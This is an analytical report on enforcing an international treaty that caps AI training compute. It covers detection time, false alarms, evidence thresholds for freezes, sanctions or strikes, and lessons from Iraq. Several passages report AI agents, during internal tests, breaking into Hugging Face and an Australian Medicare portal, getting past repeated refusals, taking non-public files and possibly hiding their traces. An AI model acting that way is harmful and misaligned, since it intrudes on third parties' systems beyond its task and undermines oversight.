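# Response speed, false alarms and escalation in enforcing an AI treaty

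## Why is it hard to respond to an AI violation both quickly and safely?

An AI treaty here means an agreement between states to limit AI development, usually by capping the computation anyone may use to make a new model. States that sign one need a plan for when they suspect another party of cheating. Responses that work within days, such as sabotage or an air strike, can hit an innocent country or start a war. Consultation and sanctions are less risky, but they may take effect only after the forbidden system exists.

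Suppose satellite images show an unexplained industrial site in a country that has joined an AI treaty. The site draws as much power as a large data centre, and an informant reports that a shipment of AI chips went there. The country has declared no facility at that location. Analysts in a rival capital think the site probably houses a secret training run, the computation that produces an AI model or trains an existing one further. They are not certain, and they do not know when any run began or how much of it remains. Their government can ask questions, demand an inspection, impose sanctions, sabotage the site or bomb it. These options take different amounts of time and do different amounts of harm if the analysts are wrong.

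### What an agreement would limit

One detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times the computation the ban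 would permit.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, so they use computation as a proxy. Operations are easier to define and count, and frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that inspectors can look for. Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and a single company, ASML, builds the lithography machines needed to make them.

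A violation is an activity that the agreement prohibits, such as an undeclared training run above the agreed size. Such a run can finish on schedule with nothing going wrong. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divides AI incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during research, and deliberate attacks that use AI. Neither kind need involve a breach of a training limit. For example, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026, and a rule about the size of training runs does not address what agents do.

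An accident calls for a warning and perhaps help from other states, while a violation calls for someone to stop the activity. The right response also depends on who is responsible. The MIRI draft obliges a government that discovers an oversized run on its own territory to report and halt it, which allows for a company having hidden the run from the government. In the case above, the accused government might not have known about the activity either.

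### The time budget

Before any response can help, somebody has to notice the run, check that it is what it seems, decide what to do about it, and wait for the chosen measure to work. The time left is the period from the start of the violation to the point after which a response no longer prevents the harm. Enforcement succeeds only if

detection + confirmation + decision + effect < time left.

The last three items on the left make up the response time, which runs from first detection to when a response takes effect. The time taken to detect the violation is extra, so a government that can act within a week of the first warning is still too late if the warning arrives in the final days of the run.

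The length of the run gives a first estimate of the time left. Once training ends, the developer can copy the finished model and move it elsewhere, and destroying the original chips no longer removes it. The length follows from a short sum:

time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that a real run achieves. The MIRI draft rates an H100 at 989 TFLOP/s, or 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, in 16-bit arithmetic. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The table shows the resulting times alongside the drafters' view of how easily states could find clusters of each size.

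| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Ease of finding the cluster, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 5 years | likely to be challenging |
| 100 | about 293 days | may be quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | about 29 days | unclear |
| 10,000 | about 2.9 days | probably relatively easy |
| 100,000 | about 7 hours | easy |

Scher and colleagues estimate two years for sixteen chips, rather than five years, because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed. Two reasonable sets of assumptions thus give estimates that differ by a factor of 2.5, so all of these figures are uncertain by about that factor.

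The clusters that are hardest to find are also slow, which is the reason for the 16-chip line. The mid-sized clusters in the table are more worrying, because a thousand chips cross the limit in a month and might escape notice. A cluster of 10,000 chips is more likely to be discovered, but its run takes under three days. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft gives a party five days to answer an inquiry, so asking questions can't prevent that breach.

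A response that comes after a violation might still prevent the harm. The drafters set the limit below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, given current algorithms, so a run can break the rule long before it produces a dangerous model. For example, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five hundred times the limit, would take about 146 days on 100,000 H100s and would cross the limit in the first seven hours. If, for illustration, detection took 60 days, confirmation 30 and the decision 14, 42 days would remain for the measure to work. Sabotage could succeed in that time, but sanctions that need several months to have an effect could not.

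The 146-day deadline is uncertain. Nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, as Scher and colleagues concede, and a half-trained model might already be dangerous. Governments would also have to guess the date from which to count the 146 days.

The real deadline would probably come sooner, because better algorithms have historically cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year. If that continues, a result that takes 146 days on those 100,000 chips would take about 49 days a year later and 16 days the year after that. On the invented schedule above, the run would be over before anyone noticed it. Progress can also come in jumps. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, produced a 7.2-fold saving on its own. The MIRI draft would restrict research for this reason.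 If the restriction held, the trend would slow, but states would depend on policing research, which is harder to observe than a data centre.

A violator can also start from a capable existing model. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each, and they have openly released the weights (the learned numerical parameters) of many of them. The MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, but 10,000 H100s can reach that limit in seven hours.

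The table counts H100s, but a chip twice as fast halves either the time or the number of chips to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, also raises the problem of low-bandwidth training, which spreads a run over machines with slow connections between them. The same computation then fits into smaller buildings or onto consumer hardware. According to the survey, detecting hidden capacity is the enforcement task most likely to fail as the threshold falls.

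The time available to respond to a violation can shrink even while both sides comply. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower that may secretly resume work. To keep its lead, the leader must detect the cheating and restart its own programme before the follower catches up, unless the agreed pause ends sooner. Computing capacity keeps growing during compliance, so a follower that cheats later can close the same gap faster. In the calibrated model, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 months after one year of compliance and 5.74 months after two. A leader that needs nine months to detect and respond is therefore safe on the day of signing but too slow a year later. The response time probably also shrinks for sanctions or strikes wherever chips keep accumulating, but these specific figures don't apply to them, because the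 model covers only the loss of a lead and a leader that responds by resuming development.

Negotiators have some say in how much time there is to respond. If a treaty destroyed existing chips and dismantled the supply chain, a violator might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. Scher and colleagues considered this but chose to keep the chips under monitoring, which gives less warning but lets people go on using existing AI.

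### Two errors and two costs of haste

A false alarm is a finding or suspicion of a violation when there is none. A missed violation is a real one that nobody detects or believes in time. With a fixed body of evidence, a government can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. If it acts on weaker signs, it will catch more cheats but also accuse more innocent parties. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but collecting it leaves fewer days to respond, so more careful analysts would not eliminate the problem.

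The right balance between speed and safety depends on how much harm one thinks a missed violation would do. MIRI's draft treaty rests on the belief that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, and that the world therefore cannot allow even one success. It presumes that any unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence. That presumption could shorten an argument about motive, but the analysts in the opening case need to know whether the suspected run exists, and the presumption doesn't help them establish that. A government that considers extinction a remote possibility would worry more about false alarms and want to wait longer.

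A hasty response risks punishing an innocent country and starting a war, and either can happen without the other. A country that loses its trade or its data centres over a mistake has good reason to leave the treaty, and other members learn that compliance did not protect it. War can follow even when the accusation is true, because a guilty state with nuclear weapons may retaliate against a strike just as an innocent one would. Stronger proof greatly lowers the risk of punishing an innocent country but lowers the risk of war much less, though it may help keep third countries out of the fight.

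### Why the mild responses tend to be slow

Planners often arrange the possible responses from mild to severe on a "response ladder". The lower rungs are questions, public censure and sanctions. These work only if the accused government feels the pressure, changes its policy and orders the chips switched off. The chips keep running in the meantime, and a guilty government can use the time spent on talks to finish the banned work.

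Sabotage and force bypass that government and act on the chips, the power supply or the building. They can be fast because they do not need the owner's consent, but the owner is likely to treat them as an attack for the same reason. A strike that needs weeks of planning and troop movements is slow and still carries this danger.

Some measures could be both fast and mild if states gave up some control over their machines in advance. Under the MIRI draft, the treaty's technical body could order a pause in a monitored run, and chips might carry a mechanism that lets the coalition switch them off remotely. The coalition could reverse either step, and neither destroys anything. But they might both fail at the hidden site in the opening case. A pause order works only if inspectors already know about the run, and remote shutdown works only on chips with a secure mechanism, which the draft estimates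 is two to five years of development away.

### What the United States and China have agreed so far

As of late November 2026, the United States and China have no binding agreement that limits AI development. A November 2024 accord commits both to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons (Los Angeles Times, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). In September 2026 they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press, 2026).

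Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump afterwards announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but their content and timing remained unknown, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains that understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

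None of these arrangements caps a training run, so there is no record of enforcement to study. Evidence about what would happen after a suspected violation has to come from draft texts, formal models and the history of other weapons.

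## What could cause a false alarm under an AI agreement?

An undeclared site that draws as much power as a large data centre does not necessarily host a secret training run. Its chips might be doing work that the treaty allows, or a private firm might have smuggled them in without the government's knowledge. An informant who reported a chip delivery might have invented it. Two governments might also agree on every fact but disagree about whether the treaty forbids the activity. Different checks would expose these mistakes, and some of those checks are years away.

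### Permitted work that resembles training

Companies use the same AI chips to train models, to run finished models for customers (called inference) and to simulate physics or screen possible drugs. All of this work draws power, gives off heat and happens in the same kind of building. A satellite image or power meter can therefore show that a site is busy but not what it is computing, and a chip count shows only what the site could compute. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that distinguishing these uses by their power draw is "likely difficult" when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive inspectors. It could become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could then learn the pattern of power use for each kind of work.

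Network traffic is stronger evidence of training, since chips that train a large model together must exchange a lot of data. Scher and Thiergart propose preventing suspicion by limiting this traffic. Each group of, say, 128 chips would have fast links inside the group and slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry text answers to customers but not enough data for an efficient large training run. But some simulations also need fast links across a whole cluster, so the people running them would have to ask for exceptions, which would bring back the suspicion.

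Monitored sites could raise false alarms too. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe a method called compute accounting, in which an operator declares its work and inspectors check whether that work explains the time its chips were running:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilisation).

Real utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming. Inspectors would assume a high figure, because otherwise a cheat could claim to be inefficient and use the spare hours for a secret run. An inefficient operator who has broken no rule could therefore raise a false alarm. Suppose 10,000 H100s run permitted work for 30 days at 35% utilisation, while the inspectors assume 50%. The declared work would then account for only 70% of the chip-hours. At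 50% utilisation, the missing 30% would be enough for about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly four times the limit in the MIRI draft.

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors assume the best utilisation that operators achieve in practice, rather than a large overestimate, and help slower operators to reach it. Assuming a lower utilisation would produce fewer false alarms, but a violator who exceeded it could hide more computation.

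### Lost chips, hidden companies and planted evidence

Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors track chips from the factory onwards, because they expect secret data centres to be hard to find. If a firm scraps broken chips without reporting it, the inspectors' records will list chips that no one can find. Smuggling causes the same discrepancy, and the records won't show whether a ministry or a private trader diverted the shipment.

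When a company or a rogue official hides an oversized run from the government, the violation is real but the accusation against the state is false. To help determine whether the state was responsible, inspectors could ask the people involved who gave the orders. Large AI projects tend to employ hundreds of people, as Baker and colleagues point out, and builders, chip suppliers and data-centre managers would also know about an undeclared site. But a state that did order the run might choose loyal staff and tell each of them very little, so a lack of witnesses would only weakly support its denial.

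Third parties might also fabricate evidence, perhaps to break up the treaty or get a rival punished. Paying whistleblowers gives them a reason to make false claims, so Baker and colleagues would consider paying only for claims that can be independently confirmed.

Digital clues are easy to fake, and recent investigations have relied on some weak ones. After AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating computer systems) attacked a government in July 2026, the Israeli security firm Dream found that the operators had written to each other in Simplified Chinese. Dream saw a high probability of a link to China but did not attribute the attack to any country (Tom's Hardware, *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI*). Taiwan confirmed that it was the victim and also declined to name a culprit (SC Media, *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems*). Google has identified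 the people behind another automated attack only as Russian-speaking (Otto 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Nothing suggests that these clues were planted, but anyone with translation software could leave messages in either language.

### Disagreement over what the limit covers

Two honest governments could count the same training run differently. Developers often repeat some calculations because that is quicker than retrieving the stored results. Baker and colleagues distinguish "model FLOP", which leaves out the repeats, from "hardware FLOP", which includes them. Under a limit of 10²⁴, a run with 8 × 10²³ distinct operations and 30% repetition would comply if measured in model FLOP but exceed the limit in hardware FLOP, with a total of 1.04 × 10²⁴.

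Developers also increasingly use existing models to write training data for new ones. One side might treat that as ordinary inference while the other counts the computation toward the new model's training run. The two sides could similarly disagree about which chips to count. By Baker and colleagues' figures, 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s, so about 50 of them would match the 16-chip threshold in the MIRI draft. An animation studio could own that many without considering itself an AI facility.

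To settle these disputes, the parties would need precise definitions in the treaty and a standing body of experts to interpret them, which Baker and colleagues recommend based on earlier arms control studies. Better sensors would not help, because nobody disputes the measurements.

### Which checks could clear an innocent party?

The table sets out the check that fits each cause and what the two reports imply about its speed.

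| Cause of the false alarm | Check that could settle it | How long it might take |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted work resembles training | Examine the code and repeat a sample of the work on computers that both sides trust | Every few days in principle, but the trusted computers still have to be built |
| Wrong inventory or private smuggling | Recount the chips on site and trace the missing ones | Inspectors could start at once if they have access; tracing could take much longer |
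| A run hidden from the government | Interview staff and officials privately | Little preparation needed; no tested estimate |
| Planted evidence | Look for independent confirmation, then visit the site | At least as long as arranging the visit |
| Disagreement about the rule | Put the question to a joint expert commission | Days for a simple clarification; open-ended if the text is ambiguous |

These are estimates from design studies, since no AI agreement has inspectors whose work could be timed. Baker and colleagues note that making a check ten times as frequent costs roughly ten times as much. They also see little value in saving a few hours when the political discussion afterwards takes days. The nearest precedent for a recount comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sometimes repeats the inventory of a nuclear plant when findings are ambiguous. The agency calls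 this time-consuming and costly.

The most direct way to check what the chips did is to repeat a sample of the work, but this can cause a false alarm because two honest runs of the same program can give slightly different results. The differences arise when chips round numbers in a different order or process requests in different batches. For inference, the operator can remove them by fixing the batches and random settings and using whole-number arithmetic. Training is harder to reproduce exactly. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which the random variation appeared small compared with the signs of cheating, but the tests were limited.

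There appears to be no measured false-alarm rate for any of these methods, whereas nuclear warning systems have a history of errors to study. Many of the tools are still designs, and Scher and Thiergart expect most technical approaches to need years of research. They also estimate that clusters of around 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small sites. Even a low false-alarm rate could cause frequent disputes. If one inspection in a hundred wrongly suggested a violation, monthly inspections of 500 sites would produce 60 false alarms a year.

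### Accidents that look like attacks

A government can also mistake an accident for sabotage by a rival, because large training runs have ordinary faults. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found up to 30 memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation, which on 100,000 devices would mean one about every two weeks. Most would do little harm, but an owner who expected sabotage might suspect it if an error stopped the run. To check, the owner could repeat the work from the last saved copy of the model. If the failure recurred, the cause would probably be in the code or data, although a saboteur might have altered those.

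OpenAI had a failure of this kind in early July 2026, when an internal software system went down. In a later technical report, OpenAI traced the outage to its own AI agents, which had entered the system without authorisation during internal testing.

The same round of tests led to the break-in at Hugging Face over the weekend of 11 and 12 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, the company did not know which model the attacker had used and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether OpenAI was affected. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, uses a talk by OpenAI to reconstruct what happened next. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack. OpenAI realised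 only then, about nine days after the break-in, that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July.

The Australian case took much longer. An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. The dates below come from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, except for the date of the public announcement, which comes from Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

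| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
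| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

The email went to a public inbox, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

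Officials also had trouble working out which other sites the agent had intruded on. They looked at three, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's, and the deputy prime minister said in September that the activity there appeared "entirely normal" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The documents released in November show that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute, so a quick all-clear can also be wrong.

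If the agent had come from a company in a rival state, Australia would probably have known nothing for months, because its own systems missed the breach. If its analysts had then found the traces themselves, they would have seen a foreign program that got past repeated refusals and took government files, and a foreign company that had kept silent about it. They would probably have concluded it was espionage, which would have been a reasonable guess because state-linked groups do use such agents. One China-linked group attacked more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and US defence companies, in 11 days in October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

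The developer would hold the best evidence that an incident was an accident. The forensic firm Asymmetric Security examined OpenAI agents' activity on 55 websites and could not tell whether the agents had hidden their traces deliberately or because of the constraints of a test (Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*). One of Asymmetric's founders notes that OpenAI holds most of the logs that record the agents' reasoning (Antena 3's *Au acționat ca niște hackeri umani*). A rival might refuse to share such logs, and if it did share them, the victim might suspect that they were forged. China's rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not necessarily to the public, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, so if the developer had been Chinese, the email that alerted Australia might never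 have arrived.

Under an AI treaty, analysts might also misread a sophisticated cyberattack as a sign that a rival had secretly trained a model above the limit. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Its AI Models Were Behind Autonomous Cyberattack On Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, guessed from the agent's sophistication that it came from a leading AI developer. He was right, and an unreleased model had carried out most of the attack. But the attackers in Taiwan built their system from freely available agent software, so an impressive attack is poor evidence of a large new training run.

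The victim could ask the rival government for an explanation, and that government could ask its companies, but a company may not know what its own agents have done. On 16 July, OpenAI did not yet know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. If it had denied involvement that day, its government could have passed on the false denial in good faith.

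## How strong must the evidence be for each response?

A government that suspects a hidden training run and cannot check the other side's denial must decide whether to ask more questions, demand a halt, impose sanctions or strike. These responses need different strengths of evidence, because a mistaken strike does far more damage than a mistaken question. The evidence threshold for a response is the probability of a real violation above which that response does more good than harm. The MIRI draft's standard, "credible evidence", does not specify this probability, but a short calculation shows what it depends on.

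### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that the violation is real, and M the loss if it succeeds. A response prevents that loss with probability e, but it also causes harm, such as lost trade or retaliation. This harm is K if the accused party is guilty and F if it is innocent. F is normally larger because it includes the harm to a compliant party and the damage to the treaty.

Doing nothing has an expected loss of pM. Responding has an expected loss of

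p[(1 − e)M + K] + (1 − p)F.

Responding is therefore better when p(eM − K) is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

p > F ÷ (F + eM − K).

The formula applies only if eM is greater than K. Otherwise the response does more harm than good even against a proven violator, so no amount of evidence could justify it. Sanctions that start to hurt only after the banned model exists fail this condition, because e is zero.

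The values below are invented, with M set at 100 and the other costs on the same scale. The freeze is a monitored halt that the inspectors can lift.

| Response | e | K | F | Evidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4% |
| Sanctions | 0.1 | 2 | 5 | 38% |
| Strike | 0.8 | 30 | 60 | 55% |

Sanctions are much milder than a strike, but they require almost as strong evidence because they seldom stop the run. The freeze requires only very weak evidence because it does little harm and is fairly effective.

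A response that passes its threshold is better than doing nothing, but another response may be better still. At a probability of 87%, the strike is worth about 36 units more than inaction, while the freeze is worth about 42 more. With these values, the strike is worth more than the freeze only above 98%. A government would therefore have reason to strike mainly when the accused refuses a freeze, or when inspectors cannot reach the site to monitor one.

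The risk of war changes the result more than any other value in the table. It adds to both K and F, since even a guilty state may retaliate. If it adds 40 units to each, the threshold for a strike rises from 55% to 91%. If it adds 50, K equals eM, and even certainty of a violation would not justify a strike.

### What a single alarm proves

Suppose that 2% of the sites that inspectors test are hiding a violation (the prior, or base rate). The test catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant sites. A flagged site then has only about a 27% chance of hiding a violation, because compliant sites are so much more numerous that they produce most of the flags. An official who took the 5% false-alarm rate to mean that a flagged site is 95% likely to be guilty would be making a serious mistake.

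Of 10,000 sites, 200 are in violation, and the test flags 180 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 compliant sites, so only 180 of the 670 alarms (27%) are real. A 27% chance that a flagged site is in violation is enough to justify a freeze, but not sanctions or a strike.

Suppose the inspectors run a second test with the same accuracy, and its errors are independent of the first test's errors. It flags 162 of the 180 real violators and about 24 of the 490 innocent parties, so after two alarms the probability of a violation is 87%. If the second test is negative, the probability drops to 3.7%, which is just under the 4% threshold, so the inspectors should lift the freeze.

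The prior matters as much as the accuracy of the test. With a prior of 0.2%, one alarm raises the probability of a violation to 3.5%, which does not justify even a freeze. With a prior of 20%, the same alarm raises it to 82%, well above the threshold for a strike. Two governments could therefore see the same evidence, calculate correctly and reach opposite decisions because one trusts the accused and the other does not. No AI treaty has a record from which to calculate a base rate, so governments would probably base their priors on their general view of the accused.

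Nuclear inspectors do set error rates in advance. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary sets the false-alarm probability for nuclear accounting at 5% or less, and lists a 90% chance of detection as "high" and 20% as "low". The invented test above roughly matches the older "high" figures. The 2022 edition gives 1% as a typical false-alarm probability and adds a middle detection level of 50%. With a 90% detection rate and a 2% prior probability of a violation, cutting the false-alarm probability from 5% to 1% would raise the chance that a single alarm is real from 27% to 65%.

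Plutonium accounting illustrates the trade-off behind these figures. Inspectors compare the stock they measure with the plant's records, and imperfect measurements normally produce some difference. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 2 kilograms and a state diverts 8 kilograms, the amount at which the IAEA says it cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. If inspectors raise an alarm at a difference of 4 kilograms, they wrongly suspect about 5% of honest plants and catch 98% of such diversions. If they wait for a difference of 6 kilograms, they wrongly suspect only 0.3% of honest plants but catch only 84% of diversions. More precise scales would reduce false alarms and catch more diversions.

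An IAEA alarm of this kind starts an investigation. The agency keeps the false-alarm rate low mainly to limit the number of discrepancies its staff must investigate, and it can ask for explanations or a special inspection before it reports a problem to anyone. The error rates were therefore meant to help inspectors decide when to look harder, not to set a standard for punishment. *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) reports that an advisory group offered the original figures in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections.

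A clean result can also be weak evidence of compliance. If a check has only a 20% chance of detecting a violation, finding nothing lowers the probability of a violation from 2% to about 1.6%. An AI inspectorate would first have to find out how good its checks are.

### Two reports from one source

The probability rises from 27% to 87% only if the tests err independently, so that an innocent party wrongly flagged by the first has just a 5% chance of being flagged by the second. The second test may repeat the first one's mistake if both rely on the same informant or the same faulty list of chips. If it does so half the time, two alarms give a probability of 40%, which is just above the threshold for sanctions and well below the one for a strike. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability stays at 27%.

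The US case against Iraq contained this error. On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons. He cited an eyewitness and said other sources had corroborated the account. Two official US investigations found that the claim rested mainly on one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. Prados (2007), in *The Record on Curveball*, compares Powell's claim with the declassified record.

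German intelligence interviewed the Iraqi informant known as Curveball but refused the CIA access to him and to the original transcripts, so American analysts worked from translations of German texts. Only one American official had met him, and that official had doubts. When CIA officers questioned the material in late 2002, the agency's weapons analysts defended it. They had already used it in a national intelligence estimate that October, so they had a stake in its being true. CIA leaders later denied that anyone had warned them, though Tyler Drumheller, the European division chief, insisted that he had.

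Several agencies had handled the same story, which made it look better supported than it was. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports that a presidential commission later called the reliance on Curveball the "primary reason" for the mistaken judgment about biological weapons. In its letter to the president, quoted by the Arms Control Association, the commission wrote that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraqi weapons.

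Analysts who suspect a secret training run would need to trace each report to its origin before counting it. An informant and a power meter can fail for different reasons, so agreement between them strengthens the case. Images of the same busy building from two satellites add much less, because the building would look just as busy if the chips were only serving customers.

### Does it pay to wait for a second check?

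With the values used so far, a strike on the first alarm would be worse on average than doing nothing. It would have a 27% chance of gaining 50 units (eM − K) and a 73% chance of losing 60, for an expected loss of about 30 units.

Checking first gives the violator more time, so suppose the strike's chance of success falls from 0.8 to 0.7. Out of 1,000 first alarms, about 269 are real. The second test confirms 242 of them and also flags 37 innocent parties. Each justified strike now gains 40 units and each mistaken one still loses 60. The average gain is about 7.5 units per first alarm, even though the government lets 27 real violators go.

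Waiting is worthwhile as long as e stays above about 0.39. At that point the threshold for a strike has risen to 87%, the most that two alarms can provide. A late response needs stronger evidence than an early one because it does the same damage for a smaller chance of success. With these numbers, a government that is nearly out of time should become more reluctant to strike, although people often assume that urgency lowers the standard of proof.

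The answer changes if suspicion is already high. With a prior of 20%, the first alarm alone raises the probability of a violation to 82%, and an immediate strike is worth +30. Checking first, with e again falling to 0.7, is worth slightly less, at +28.9. The check is still accurate, but it now spares few innocent parties, and the delay makes the strike less likely to succeed. A freeze could remove this trade-off if it actually stopped the run, because the strike would then be as likely to succeed after the check as before it.

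Governments disagreed about all of these quantities at once over Iraq. UN inspectors returned on 27 November 2002 after four years away. In January 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, expected to give credible assurance about nuclear weapons "within the next few months" if Iraq cooperated, according to UN News' *IAEA chief* (2003). According to the United Nations (2003) summary of the Security Council meeting on 7 March, Hans Blix's commission, which covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles, had by then carried out more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites. The IAEA had carried out 218 at 141 sites and had found no plausible sign of a revived nuclear programme.

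Some of the accusers' evidence had also been discredited. Dawn's *ElBaradei debunks proof against Iraq as fake* reports that ElBaradei told the Council that documents describing a uranium deal between Iraq and Niger were not authentic. Blix said that verifying disarmament would take months, not weeks or years, even with active Iraqi help.

The inspectors had found one real breach, the Al-Samoud 2 missile, which could fly beyond the permitted 150 kilometres. By 7 March Iraq had destroyed 34 of these missiles under supervision. Large gaps remained in the records, including how much anthrax Iraq had destroyed in 1991. France, Russia and China wanted the inspections to continue. The United States and Britain judged Iraq by whether it had cooperated fully and immediately, and Blix agreed that it had not cooperated immediately. Powell argued that even the limited progress had come from the threat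 of force.

These positions amount to different rules of evidence. Hundreds of empty searches count in the accused's favour if inspectors must find a weapon, but missing records can count as guilt if the accused must prove that it has none. An innocent government that destroyed its weapons without keeping good records may be unable to prove this.

The prior mattered too, because Iraq had built banned weapons before. Suppose, for illustration, that a government was 90% confident that Iraq had hidden stockpiles. If it thought inspectors had an 80% chance of finding any such stockpiles within three months, a search that found nothing in that time would lower its confidence to 64%, still above the invented threshold for a strike. If it put the inspectors' chance at 95%, its confidence would fall to 31%. The dispute over whether to wait was therefore partly about how good the inspectors were.

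The inspectors withdrew on 17 March, before the invasion, with their nuclear finding unchanged, according to UN News' *IAEA should return to Iraq as soon as possible, Security Council told*. They turned out to be right, though that does not by itself prove that the decision to invade was unreasonable on the evidence of the time. Still, the case for a few more months of inspections was strong, because inspectors were producing new evidence every week and their presence would have made any secret programme harder to run. Supporters of the war could reply that Iraq might have stopped cooperating once the troops went home.

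Delay without new evidence would have been much less valuable. From 1998 to 2002 the IAEA studied Iraq by satellite and other remote means, but could not reach any conclusion about its compliance. "No remote analysis can replace on-site inspection," ElBaradei said in a statement published by the IAEA.

### What if the violation could cause extinction?

A value of 100 for M is far too small for anyone who shares MIRI's fear of extinction. If M is a million and the other values stay the same, the threshold for a strike falls to 0.0075%, or about 1 in 13,000. A government would then bomb a site before any alarm, because the 2% prior already exceeds the threshold. A negative test would not stop it either, since the probability would still be 3.7%. In the earlier example of 500 monitored sites, the 60 false alarms a year would lead to 60 attacks a year on innocent parties.

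The arithmetic in this argument is sound, but one problem is that M should be the expected loss from the particular run under suspicion. The MIRI limit includes a safety margin, so most runs slightly above it would not end the world. If such a run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a million-unit loss, M would be 1,000 and the threshold about 7%. This objection is much weaker for a run hundreds of times over the limit.

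The costs of a strike must also be higher than 30 and 60 if it might start a nuclear war. If a strike has a 10% chance of starting a war as bad as extinction, the threshold is 12.5%, however large M becomes. But many people who worry about extinction would say that a nuclear war is much less bad because it leaves survivors. If war is only a tenth as bad, the threshold falls to about 1.3%, and the 2% prior is again enough for a strike. Better intelligence will not settle this disagreement, because it is about how bad nuclear war is compared with extinction.

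Damage to the treaty is a better reason for restraint, because it matters most to those who most fear extinction. If a wrongful strike drove countries out of the agreement, and that raised the chance of extinction by even 5 percentage points, F would include 5% of M and the threshold would be about 6%, before counting any risk of war. Repeated mistakes would do more damage. This argument would not persuade a government that expects the treaty to collapse anyway.

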